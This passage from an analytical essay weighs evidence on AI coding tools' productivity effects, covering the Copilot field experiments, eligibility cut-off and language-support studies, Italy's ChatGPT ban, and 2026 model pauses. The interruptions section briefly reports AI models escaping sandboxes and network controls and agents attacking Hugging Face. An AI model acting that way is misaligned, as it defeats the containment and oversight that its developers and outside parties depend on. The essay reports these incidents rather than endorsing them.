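The formula gives the effect on compliers only under certain conditions. Randomisation guarantees just one of them, that the groups are alike on average before the experiment. The groups were mostly alike, and pull requests per week hardly differed at any of the companies. At Accenture, the group offered Copilot made more commits than the control group before the experiment (3.64 a week compared with 2.56), but a steady difference like this does not matter much when the analysis compares each developer with their own earlier output.

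**Assignment must affect output only through use of Copilot.** Randomisation cannot ensure this. At Accenture, managers knew which developers to encourage, and they may have encouraged them in other ways or expected more of them. The training could also have taught something useful to people who never used Copilot. Microsoft's plain email is less likely to have had such effects.

Spillovers between developers are a problem at all three companies. Reviewing the extra code that Copilot users write may lower the output of colleagues in the control group, which would make Copilot look better than it is. Tips shared by Copilot users would have the opposite effect. Randomising whole teams keeps most of these spillovers within one group. Microsoft did this for about two thirds of its developers, but Accenture randomised everyone individually.

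The control group's later access to Copilot could bias the estimates if practice with the tool raises output. By January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's offered group had adopted Copilot, compared with 64.0% of the control group, so assignment still predicted adoption, but adopters in the offered group had typically had more practice. Cui and colleagues use this later period and say that the control group's access poses no problem for identification, which is true if the gain from Copilot does not depend on how long a person has used it. In a comparison that does not rely on random assignment, the estimated gain in pull requests was 2% in a developer's first three months with Copilot and 11% after that. The randomised estimates were 32% for both periods, but their margins of error are too wide to show whether the gain grows with practice.

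**The offer must not put anybody off.** Suppose the offer leads 35% of people to use a tool, and each gains 20%. Another 5% refuse it because their manager is pushing it, though they would otherwise have used it and gained 60%. Output rises by only 7 − 3 = 4% and use rises by 30 points, so the formula gives 4 / 0.30 ≈ 13%, even though the tool helps all of these people by at least 20%. This is unlikely to have mattered while the control groups were locked out. Only ten control-group developers at Microsoft and one at Accenture got Copilot early, so hardly anyone could have used it *because* they weren't offered it. After access opened, a few people might have behaved this way, most plausibly at Accenture.

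**Assignment must raise use enough.** The experiments were weakest on this condition. The formula divides by the gap in use between the two groups, so a small gap magnifies any error in the measured difference in output. After Microsoft's first email, the gap was about 8 percentage points. If merely being chosen had raised output by 1%, the estimate at that point would have been about 12 points too high. With Accenture's gap of roughly 60 points, the same 1% would have added less than 2 points. At the manufacturer, the gap began to shrink almost immediately, because every team was invited within six weeks.

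Cui and colleagues give more weight to weeks when the gap in Copilot use between the treatment and control groups was large. At Microsoft, this favours the weeks around March 2023, after the reminders and before the control group caught up. The weighting makes the estimate more precise, but if Copilot's effect changed as the tool improved or developers gained experience, it also pulls the estimate towards the effect in those weeks.

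### Results

Developers who used Copilot because of the experiments completed an estimated 26.08% more pull requests, which Cui and colleagues treat as completed tasks. The standard error is 10.3 (standard errors are in brackets in the table), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

| | Effect of assignment alone | Effect of use | 95% interval for use | Weight in combined estimate |
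|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3.9% (3.8) | 27.4% (12.9) | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 9.4% (9.7) | 17.9% (18.7) | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Manufacturer | – | 54.0% (42.6) | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 4.7% (3.6) | 26.1% (10.3) | 6% to 46% | |

The combined figure weights each company by the precision of its estimate. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but has only 6% of the weight, because its teams had different access for only a short time. Most of the evidence for the 26% therefore comes from about 1,500 developers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

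Even large samples gave imprecise results because pull requests are rare and uneven. Before the experiment, Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 a week and Accenture's 0.13. An 18% increase at Accenture is one extra pull request per developer about every 43 weeks.

The effects of assignment alone come from the weeks before the control groups got access, so dividing them by the gap in use does not give the figures in the next column. For those weeks, the combined effect of use was 20%, with an interval from −8% to 48%. Using the whole period without the weights gives 19%, and its interval also includes zero. The estimates are fairly similar in size, but the statistical significance of the headline figure depends on using the later data and weighting it.

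The weighting is sensible, and Cui and colleagues explain it openly, but nobody had committed to it beforehand. Peng registered the trial in October 2024, after all three experiments had ended. The combined estimate also leaves out an earlier trial that Accenture abandoned when it laid off 42% of the participants. The estimate for the 204 who remained was −39%, with a standard error of 37, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%, with an interval from 2% to 41%. Leaving that trial out is fair because its records of who used Copilot are incomplete, but its result still shows how widely such estimates can vary. The abstract of the published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds a warning that results vary across experiments.

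Results for other outputs are mixed. Commits rose by 14% (standard error 10), and builds, in which a developer compiles code to see whether it works, rose by 38% (standard error 13). Developers may have run more builds because they did more work or because they used more trial and error. At Accenture, builds nearly doubled and the share that succeeded fell by 17%, which suggests that developers were accepting suggestions and then checking whether they ran. At Microsoft, the build success rate barely changed, and reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of the code.

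Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the random assignment, by comparing the change in output among developers who had adopted Copilot with the change among those who had not yet adopted it. This gave 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% from the randomised estimate, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The gaps could partly be noise, and the two methods estimate the effect for somewhat different groups of developers. Still, these results don't show whether an analyst correcting ordinary usage data for selection should raise the estimate or lower it.

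Later experiments have not settled the size of the effect either. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, write that some randomised field experiments with developers found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise.

### Differences by experience

Microsoft's records included each developer's hiring date and level. Developers with less than the median tenure completed an estimated 39% more pull requests with Copilot, compared with 13% more for those with longer tenure. The estimated increases were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones.

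These gaps are large, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13). In an earlier draft, Cui and colleagues reported that Copilot significantly raised output for recent hires but not for longer-serving developers. This is only weak evidence that the two groups differ, because one estimate can be clearly above zero and the other not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In the later version, they call the evidence suggestive.

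Longer-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after trying it. The analysis still counts those who stopped as adopters, so some of the longer-serving group's smaller gain may reflect less use. But they may have stopped because Copilot did little for them, in which case it is hard to separate the effect of using it less from that of benefiting less when they used it.

The pattern fits METR's early-2025 trial, where AI slowed down developers who knew their projects very well. It might not hold for agents, which need somebody to divide up the work and judge the result. Bennett (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment at a firm's sites in India that will test the opposite prediction, that the effect of AI access grows with expertise. The answer matters a good deal for AI laboratories, where experienced researchers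 make many of the important decisions.

### What an AI laboratory would need

A laboratory could not repeat the Copilot design by offering AI to half its staff, because they all use it already. It could randomise early access to a new model, or a larger allowance for running agents. As in METR's pilot with a fixed research task, this would measure only the gain over the older model or the smaller allowance.

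Some people would need access regardless of the lottery result. At Microsoft, the few control-group developers who got Copilot early were working on related tools. In an AI laboratory, a large share of the staff build, test or secure the new model, so they would be eager adopters as defined in the table above. They may also gain the most from the model, but the experiment would not measure their gain.

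Keeping the control group from using the tool would be harder than it was in 2022. When Microsoft rolled out command-line agents in early 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers were much more likely to try one if their colleagues had. The odds were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager were using one. Some of this difference arises because similar people tend to work together, but a laboratory would still be wise to randomise whole departments or groups of teams, although this would leave it with far fewer units to compare.

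Small effects are hard to detect with few participants. With 1,521 developers, Microsoft's experiment estimated the effect of assignment with a standard error of 3.8%. If output varied as much in a laboratory with 500 researchers, the standard error would be about 6.7%. Dividing that by an 80-point gap in use between the groups gives a standard error of 8.4% for the effect of using the tool, or a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way. The laboratory could not tell an uplift of 1.1 from no effect, but it could easily detect a doubling or the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. If the gap in use were only 30 points, the margin would grow to about 44 points, and the laboratory could still detect a doubling.

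Those figures assume an output as frequent as pull requests. Research results are rarer, so the margins would be wider. Counting pull requests instead would be riskier than it was with autocomplete, because an agent that writes whole pull requests can change their size, which Cui and colleagues rely on staying fairly stable within a company.

Sharing computing power creates a spillover that the three companies hardly had to consider. Suppose two equal groups of researchers each run 50 experiments a week, together using all the laboratory's capacity. A new agent lets one group prepare twice as many. If the laboratory shares out capacity in proportion to demand, that group now runs 67 and the other 33. Comparing the groups gives an uplift of 2, although the laboratory still runs 100 experiments a week. Giving each group its own fixed allocation of computing power would prevent this. Any remaining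 difference in results would then come from choosing, designing and analysing experiments better, which is much closer to researcher uplift.

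## Eligibility rules: who was given GitHub Copilot first

Companies rarely give out a new tool at random, but they often use a rule to decide who gets it. If users can't influence whether they qualify, the rule creates a natural experiment. Two studies use rules that GitHub set for early versions of Copilot. One compares developers whose projects ranked just high enough for free access with developers who narrowly missed it. The other compares projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages it didn't support. Copilot was still mainly an autocomplete tool, so the studies' designs are more useful now than their estimates.

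### Comparing developers on either side of a cut-off

GitHub released Copilot to the general public in June 2022, after a year-long preview. It cost $10 a month after a free trial, but was free for students and some maintainers, the people who run open-source projects and decide which changes to accept. GitHub ranked projects by a secret formula and gave a year's free access to the maintainers of projects ranked above a cutoff.

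Comparing all eligible maintainers with all the others would introduce selection bias, because people who run very popular projects have more bug reports to answer and probably differ in many other ways. This bias is much smaller near the cut-off. GitHub's *Inside the research*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives the example of a rule that admits the top 500,000 projects. The projects ranked 499,999 and 500,001 are probably very similar, and which one gets in is a matter of luck.

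Two projects are too few to learn anything from, so analysts use a wider band and allow for gradual change across it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In its simplest form it estimates

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E_{it} + \beta_2 R_{it} + \beta_3 (E_{it} \times R_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *Y* is maintainer *i*'s outcome in week *t*, *R* is her project's distance from the cut-off in ranks (negative if it qualifies), and *E* is 1 if she is eligible and 0 otherwise. The equation fits a straight line on each side of the cut-off, and β₁ is the jump between the lines there. If coding rose steadily from 40% of activity at rank −100 to 50% at rank 100, its share would average 5 percentage points lower among eligible maintainers than among the others, but the lines would meet at the cut-off and β₁ would correctly be zero. The method assumes that, without free access,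 no outcome would have jumped at the cut-off.

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to maintainers who had not used Copilot during the preview. It uses weekly records for 50,032 of them from the first year after the public release, and follows the effects for a second year. The main comparison covers the roughly 5,500 maintainers within 100 ranks of the cut-off. The researchers keep the cut-off's true rank secret and label it zero. A maintainer with several projects is assigned the best rank that any of those projects has reached so far.

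The rule changed the price of Copilot more than access to it. Ineligible maintainers could use the trial, pay, or get a licence through an employer. In the first year, 10% of ineligible maintainers near the cut-off used Copilot at some point, compared with about 16% of eligible maintainers. Use among eligible maintainers was so low partly because GitHub didn't tell them they qualified, and they found out only when they applied.

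### Coding and project management

Hoffmann and colleagues sorted each maintainer's public GitHub activity into types. Coding includes uploading commits and opening pull requests, while project management includes reviewing other people's changes and assigning, labelling or closing issues (bug reports and requests). At the cut-off, eligibility raised coding's share of activity by 5.4 percentage points, from 43.4%, and lowered project management's share by 10.0 percentage points, from 40.2%. Both effects shrank in the second year.

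The researchers' explanation is that maintainers used Copilot to solve problems they would otherwise have taken to other people. Eligible maintainers uploaded more commits directly and asked for fewer reviews. The increase in coding was larger for people with newer GitHub accounts (11.2 points) than for those with older ones (2.5 points).

These are shares of logged actions, so they don't show how many hours moved from one kind of work to the other. For example, a maintainer might log 44 coding actions, 40 management actions and 16 others in a month. If Copilot leads her to upload the same work in smaller pieces, making 55 coding actions, coding rises from 44% to 50% of the total and management falls from 40% to 36%, even though she spends her time as before. Private projects are also missing from the data, and 45.5% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the maintainer did nothing in public.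 The study therefore doesn't estimate uplift, and its evidence about how people divide their time is indirect.

### Is the jump too large?

Only about 16% of eligible maintainers near the cut-off ever used Copilot. If all of them had started with a typical share of project management and given it up entirely, the average share would have fallen by about 6.5 points, but the reported fall is 10. The results for collaboration are even harder to explain. Eligible maintainers worked with 17 fewer people on average, compared with a baseline of 22. If every Copilot user had stopped working with anyone, the average would have fallen by only 3.5.

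One possible explanation is that the records miss use through employers' licences. Copilot users may also have had unusually many collaborators. A project's maintainers all qualify together, so one person's use could also reduce the number of issues that reach her colleagues. But these effects would have to be very large, and I think the two groups more likely differed in ways unrelated to Copilot.

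Other estimates from the same study also suggest this:

| Comparison | Change in coding share | Change in project-management share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100 ranks of the cut-off | +5.4 points | −10.0 points |
| Within 35 ranks (coding) or 38 ranks (management) | +2.3 | −5.1 |
| Change from before to after the public release | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Students and non-students, change from before to after | +1.0 | −1.3 |

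A narrower band should make the two sides more alike, and it roughly halves both estimates. The before-and-after comparison in the third row removes any steady difference between the groups that existed before the release, which cuts the effect on project management by two thirds. It also determines maintainers' eligibility by their rank in the first week. In the main analysis, maintainers whose projects became more popular during the year could move to the eligible side, so some of the jump may reflect what happens to growing projects. The third row probably gives the most credible estimate for maintainers. The students in the last row are a different population, and GitHub gave them a free year when others got only a short trial.

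Deliberate manipulation seems unlikely. A maintainer could try to make her project more popular, but she couldn't see the ranking and didn't know the cut-off. Manipulation should also have left a cluster of maintainers just inside the cut-off, and Hoffmann and colleagues found no significant one. They also found no significant jump at the cut-off in followers, account age or the number of achievement badges on maintainers' profiles. The evidence on badges is contradictory, though. The jump was 0.04 in this check but 1.8 when the researchers treated badges as an outcome in the weekly data, and they presented the larger jump as a sign that Copilot had not harmed maintainers' work.

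The weekly estimates have standard errors of about 0.2 points, but the true uncertainty is probably much greater. The standard errors appear to be calculated as if each week were new evidence, although a maintainer's cumulative share of coding hardly changes from one week to the next. Hoffmann and colleagues write that Copilot access was the only policy that changed at the cut-off, but outsiders can't check this while the ranking is secret.

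Even a perfect estimate would describe only maintainers near the eligibility cutoff. The band of 100 ranks contains about 11% of the maintainers in the study. Maintainers of far more popular projects also had free access, but there are no ineligible maintainers at their rank to compare them with. They might gain more from Copilot because they have so much to do, or less because most of their work is answering other people. Extending the fitted lines to them would be guesswork. Any effect of *using* Copilot would apply to a still smaller group, the compliers near the cutoff.

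### Comparing supported and unsupported languages

The second study, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024), uses a difference in language support rather than a cut-off. Copilot initially supported Python but not R, another language popular for data analysis. According to the paper, the underlying model could handle R, but GitHub left it out for business reasons. If so, the decision had little to do with how fast R projects were growing.

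The researchers took 1,187 Python packages (bundles of code that other programs can use) and matched each with an R package that had been similarly active before Copilot. They then compared the change in commits after October 2021, when they date Copilot's launch, with the change in R packages over the same period. This is a difference-in-differences design:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{Python after} - \text{Python before}) - (\text{R after} - \text{R before})$$

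If Python packages went from 17 to 21 commits a quarter while R packages fell from 17 to 15, the estimated effect would be 4 − (−2) = 6 commits a quarter. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. The data stop at the end of 2022 because R developers could then use ChatGPT as a coding assistant too.

As a second test, the researchers compared how the Python packages changed from 2020 to 2022 with how the same packages changed from 2016 to 2018. This comparison doesn't use R, but it assumes that the two periods would have been alike without Copilot, which is doubtful because the later one includes the pandemic.

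| Extra commits per package per quarter | Python compared with R | Python compared with its own past |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 4.9 to 6.8 (28% to 40%) | 3.4 to 4.6 (20% to 27%) |
| Commits that add a new function | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Commits that don't | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| New features, judged by commit message | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Maintenance, judged by commit message | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The ranges for all commits come from three statistical methods, and the other rows use the method that gave the largest totals. GPT-4o sorted the commit messages. Releases of new package versions rose by only 10% to 13% compared with R, which is between a quarter and a half of the gain in commits. Demirer and colleagues found a smaller fraction, one sixth, across later tools.

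Yeverechyahu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped more with incremental work, such as fixing bugs, than with new functionality. They argue that existing code contains much more information about what a fix should look like than about which feature to build. This would matter for AI research, where deciding what to try is a large part of the job.

The evidence for the shift is mixed, however. Maintenance is about twice as common as feature work, so the same percentage increase in both would add more maintenance commits. Relative to the whole-sample average, the Python–R estimates show a larger rise for new features (46%) than for maintenance (36%). But commits without new functions rose proportionally more than those with them (45% and 32%), and estimates in logarithms show a larger rise in incremental work under both classifications. Copilot may therefore have shifted the balance,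 but the estimated size of the shift depends heavily on the measure.

The researchers also report that the gap widened after GitHub upgraded the model in June 2022. But GitHub opened Copilot to the general public that month, so their estimate can't separate the effect of the better model from that of having more users.

### Did Python and R packages differ anyway?

The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' commit trends before October 2021. This offers only limited reassurance that the groups were comparable, because matching packages on their earlier activity makes their earlier trends similar by construction.

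Matching can even create an effect where there is none. The Python packages came from a list of the 2,000 most popular, while the R packages came from the language's whole central archive. Suppose an R package normally gets 10 commits a quarter but averaged 17 over a busy couple of years. It would match a Python package that always gets 17. When the R package returned to normal, the estimated effect of Copilot would be 7 extra commits a quarter. It is unclear how often this happened, but it would help explain why the comparison without R gives smaller effects.

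The estimate's size is another reason for caution. In Hoffmann and colleagues' full sample, 16% of maintainers used Copilot in its first year on general release. If about 16% of Python contributors did too, and they had been making about 16% of commits, they would have had to make 175% to 250% more commits on average to raise the total by 28% to 40%. The experiments at three companies found that using the same kind of tool raised commits by about 14%. Hoffmann and colleagues' sample leaves out people who joined the preview, and heavy contributors may have been keener to adopt Copilot, so the required gain could be much smaller. It would probably still be too large for autocomplete alone to produce.

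Some R developers may also have had Copilot. GitHub (2021) said the preview worked with "a broad set of frameworks and languages" and especially well with five, including Python. GitHub's *Technical Preview* page claimed that Copilot understood dozens of languages. If some R developers used it, the comparison understates the effect. Yeverechyahu and colleagues repeated the analysis with Rust as the supported language and Haskell as the unsupported one, and found similar patterns in 1,373 matched pairs. This makes it less likely that something else specific to Python explains the result. But Rust wasn't among the five languages in the announcement, so the difference in support between Rust and Haskell may have been smaller than the design assumes.

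Spillovers could push the estimate the other way. A statistician who maintains packages in both Python and R might spend more evenings on Python because Copilot makes it easier. Her Python commits would rise and her R commits would fall, so the calculation would count the same evening twice, even if she produced no more in total.

### Rules for newer tools

AI companies still limit access in ways that could support these designs. They may release a model to selected organisations first, give vetted users a less restricted version through a trusted-access programme, or raise a customer's usage limits once its spending passes a set amount. It is unclear whether anyone has used such a rule to estimate uplift.

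Staged releases suit a difference-in-differences design only if the company doesn't choose the first organisations for reasons related to their growth. A laboratory that gives a new model to its fastest-growing customers first would see their output rise faster whether or not the model helps. The gap between stages also has to be long enough for output to change. A few weeks might be enough to see more commits, but few research projects finish that quickly.

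**Trusted-access programmes** could work like GitHub's ranking if reviewers scored every application and admitted those above a fixed cutoff. But reviewers who know the cutoff may raise a favoured applicant's score above it, which is harder to rule out than manipulation by applicants who can't see their score.

Customers can see the spending cut-off for each usage tier and choose how much to spend, so a team that expects a busy month can buy its way into the next tier. Its extra output would then look like an effect of the higher limit. An unannounced change to the cut-offs would be more useful, because some customers would move up without having done anything differently.

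Inside a laboratory, managers might score research proposals and give extra agent capacity to those above a cut-off. The main problem would be that too few researchers fall near the cut-off. If 11% did, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' study, a laboratory of 500 researchers would have only 55 to compare. If output varied as much as it did at Microsoft, comparing two random halves of that group would give a standard error of about 20%. Fitting a slope on each side of the cut-off would roughly double that, so the laboratory could barely detect a doubling of output. It would do better to give the extra capacity to the clearly strong proposals and draw lots among the borderline ones, because it would then not need to fit slopes and the standard error would return to about 20%.

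## Loss of access: Italy's ChatGPT ban and interruptions at AI laboratories

A ban, an outage or a safety pause takes a tool away from everybody in a country or company at once, whether or not they would agree to give it up. Many developers refused when METR asked them to do half their work without AI. The date of the loss is also unrelated to how busy any one developer is. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that this allows a more precise estimate than gradual adoption, where people choose whether and when to start.

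### Withdrawal and adoption

By the time people lose a tool, they have usually reorganised their work around it. Write Y(a, w) for a person's output, where a is 1 if she has the tool and w is 1 if she has organised her work around it. Then

$$\text{adoption effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) \qquad\qquad \text{withdrawal effect} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$$

Suppose a developer finished 10 tasks a month before she had a coding agent and finishes 12 with it. She has since taken on a project in a language she can't write unaided, so in a month without access to the agent she finishes only 8. Adoption gave her an uplift of 12/10, or 1.2, but the month without the agent would give an estimate of 12/8, or 1.5. The second figure is higher because she lost access while her work depended on the agent, and the gap would shrink if the loss lasted long enough for her to change her projects back.

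A short loss of access can also understate the effect of adoption. If the agent had already drafted several weeks' worth of code, she could spend the month checking and submitting it, and might finish 11 tasks. So a withdrawal estimate can be higher or lower than the gain from adoption.

### The Italian ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, citing privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. At the time, ChatGPT answered questions and wrote pieces of code on request, but developers had to copy the code into their projects themselves.

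Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, apply difference-in-differences to public GitHub records of about 36,000 developers, using Austria, France and Spain as the comparison group. They compare the last Monday to Thursday in March with the first Monday to Thursday in April, stopping there because the Easter holiday began that Friday. Their main outcome is whether a developer produced any output, such as uploaded code, on a given day. They class developers as less experienced if they opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, as about half the sample did.

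The ban had no significant effect on overall output, either for all developers together or for experienced ones. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat closing issues as routine work. The share of days on which experienced developers closed an issue fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0%, but this result is only marginally significant.

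Bonabi and colleagues study the same ban over 16 weeks and report the opposite for newcomers. They match Italian developers with similar ones in France and Portugal and count each person's weekly commits, pull requests and new projects. Commits make up about 90% of the total.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 36,000 | 88,022 before matching |
| Window | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
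| Outcome | Any output that day | Number of actions a week |
| Effect of ban on everyone | +0.6 points from 23% (95% interval −0.9 to +2.1) | −6.4% (−10% to −2%) |
| Effect on newer accounts | +1.9 points (−0.2 to +4.0) | −15.2% (newest quarter) |
| Effect on older accounts | −0.8 points (−2.9 to +1.3) | No significant change |

A fall of 6.4% corresponds to an uplift of 1/0.936, or about 1.07, averaged over users and non-users of ChatGPT.

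### Explaining the rise among newcomers

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave wrong answers which inexperienced developers couldn't recognise, so losing access kept them from wasting time on its errors. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Consistent with this explanation, they found that inexperienced developers' proposed changes were accepted more often during the ban. The effect shrank over time, possibly because these developers regained access to ChatGPT, preferring it to learning the skills themselves. Kreitmeir and Raschky also allow that ChatGPT may simply have distracted people.

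The evidence that newcomers reacted differently is weaker than it looks. In the main measure, the gap between the two experience groups is 2.7 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so chance could explain it. With another definition of output, the rise among newcomers remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, but the gap between the groups is even smaller.

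People in Italy could easily get round the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped there, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot still worked. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Google's Bard did too, but Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe. Workarounds would normally pull the estimate towards zero, so Kreitmeir and Raschky call their results a lower bound. But if some newcomers replaced ChatGPT with Copilot, and Copilot suited their work better, their output could have risen for that reason, and the rise would not be evidence that AI had been holding them back.

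Neither dataset records who used ChatGPT, which had been public for only four months. If a quarter of the newcomers used it for programming, and only they reacted, the average rise of 1.9 percentage points would mean a rise of about 8 points for each user, from 23% of days to 31%. The fall that Bonabi and colleagues report for the newest accounts would mean the same quarter lost about 60% of their output, assuming they had previously produced as much as everyone else. Both effects seem too large for an early chatbot with substitutes available. If half of the newcomers used it, both effects would be half as large and more plausible.

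**Activity is also a poor measure of value here.** Without ChatGPT, a developer may upload a failed attempt on Monday and the fix on Tuesday, instead of finished code on Monday. Her active days double, although she has fixed the same bug a day later. Kreitmeir and Raschky get similar results when they count uploads instead, but that measure has the same problem.

### Why the two studies disagree

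Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture the effect, because developers work in cycles of design, coding and testing. This is a fair objection to drawing long-run conclusions from four days of data, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that Italian output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban than in the week before, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall over almost exactly the same days. The difference must come from the comparison countries, the matching, the outcomes measured or chance.

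The 6.4% figure also depends on how far back the comparison goes. Italian activity was about 6% higher, relative to France and Portugal, in the first two weeks of February than just before the ban. If the comparison starts four weeks before the ban instead of eight, averaging the weekly estimates gives a fall of about 4%. None of the differences before the ban is statistically significant on its own, but they are about as large as the ban's estimated effect.

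Output returned to its earlier level in the four weeks after access came back, as it should have if ChatGPT had been helping. This recovery is the strongest evidence that the ban reduced output. Bonabi and colleagues also report that reviews, issues and discussions were 9.6% higher after the ban than before it, which they attribute to ChatGPT access. But Italians had access in both periods, so access alone can't explain the rise.

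Both studies treat thousands of developers as independent observations, although the ban was one event in one country. A trade fair or an early start to the Easter holidays in Italy could have affected all the Italian developers at once, and the standard errors would not reflect it. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore repeated their analysis for two periods without a ban, including the week before Easter 2022, and found mostly small and insignificant effects. Two periods are too few to show how much activity in Italy normally diverges from activity in neighbouring countries.

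Together, the studies don't establish whether ChatGPT raised or lowered output in 2023. They provide even less evidence about current agents, which developers depend on far more.

### Outages, limits and regional blocks

The ban remains unusual among natural experiments. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses it alongside several that rely on the introduction of Copilot. No study of outages in the coding tools of 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published, and it is unclear whether anyone has used sudden usage limits or other regional blocks as natural experiments.

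Outages are common enough to study, but most are too short to give a reliable estimate of AI's effect on output. A developer who loses her agent for three hours can answer email and do the coding later. If she finishes one task instead of three on Tuesday and five instead of three on Wednesday, an analyst who looked only at Tuesday would conclude that the agent triples her output, although she lost no output over the two days. The analyst would need to follow output for at least several days after the outage. Services may also fail because demand is high, so outages may cluster in busy hours. Comparing the affected developers with users of another provider in the same hours would remove much of that problem.

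Individual usage limits are less useful as experiments because people reach them when they have the most to do. A limit that changes for everyone on the same date is better if nobody expects it. But Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that subscribers to its Fable 5 model would have to use separate credits after 7 July, which gave them a week to bring work forward. Doing so would raise output before the change and lower it afterwards, even if the model had no effect on productivity.

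### The interruptions of 2026

Several interruptions in 2026 took tools away from people who build AI, or from their customers.

| Interruption | Who lost what | Length | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | A limited group inside the company lost one model | Unpublished; access returned some weeks before 20 July | New safeguards that could halt sessions |
| OpenAI's research clusters, from July | Research runs lost frontier models that could execute code or use online tools | Varied by workload; some Astra work still on hold on 18 August | Two-week halt to some training |
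| OpenAI's most capable models, from September | Runs involving tool use; exact scope unclear | No end date announced | Halt to training and evaluation |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, from 12 June | All customers lost the model but kept older ones | 19 days | Stricter filter and new usage caps on return |

OpenAI's long-horizon model can work on a problem for days without supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company paused internal access after the model got round restrictions, in one case by finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Because users didn't choose the timing, comparing their output before and during the pause could help estimate the model's effect. But OpenAI has not published how many people had access or what they used instead. The early version of the new safeguards also interrupted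 work unnecessarily, so output after the pause would reflect a different tool.

The July interruption followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then cleared workloads one at a time. Unlike the Copilot experiment, in which teams received access in random order, OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, and other workloads waited until they met new security requirements. Any difference between early and late workloads could therefore reflect the kind of work involved.

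OpenAI's September pause began after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's network controls. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether staff lost access to coding agents as a result. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't specify how long the pause would last or which other models it covered.

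These pauses fail as instruments because they affected output in ways besides removing a tool. Suppose losing agents cuts researchers' output by 20%, and a halt to training cuts what remains by 30% because they have no new models to study. Output falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of its usual level. Attributing the whole fall to the loss of agents would give an estimated uplift of 1/0.56, or about 1.8, when losing the agents alone implies 1/0.8, or 1.25. The estimate could also be too low if the halt freed computing power for other experiments. Moving researchers to security work causes a similar problem, because their usual output falls whether or not they needed the missing tool.

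### The suspension of Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 comes closer to a usable experiment because it followed an order from outside the company and didn't stop anyone's training runs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order, received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

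Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before it was suspended, which is too short to reorganise their work around it. The suspension therefore resembles a delay in adoption more than the loss of an established tool. Customers also kept Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, so a comparison would estimate only what Fable 5 added to it. Those who tried Fable 5 in those three days were probably unusually keen. The restored version also sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8 than the original had.

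For this purpose, the order is most interesting because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's statements don't establish whether US staff kept internal access. If they did, nationality would have decided who could use the models, and an analyst could compare the change in output between the two groups. Nobody could have changed nationality to get access, and both groups would have shared the same projects and computing power. But foreign researchers could have asked American colleagues to run the models for them, and the order might have distracted them in ways unrelated to losing the tool. The two groups might also have done different jobs.

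### Turning an interruption into an estimate

A laboratory would need records that begin well before a pause and continue for weeks after it:

- which models each person could use, hour by hour, and how much of her work she did with them;
- which tools she switched to, including older models;
- when she started and finished code changes, experiments and analyses, so that postponed work doesn't look like lost work;
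- her share of computing power, and any move to different duties;
- why each person or workload regained access when it did.

With these records, analysts could compare people who depended heavily on the missing tool with people who barely used it:

$$\text{fall in output}_i = \alpha + \beta s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

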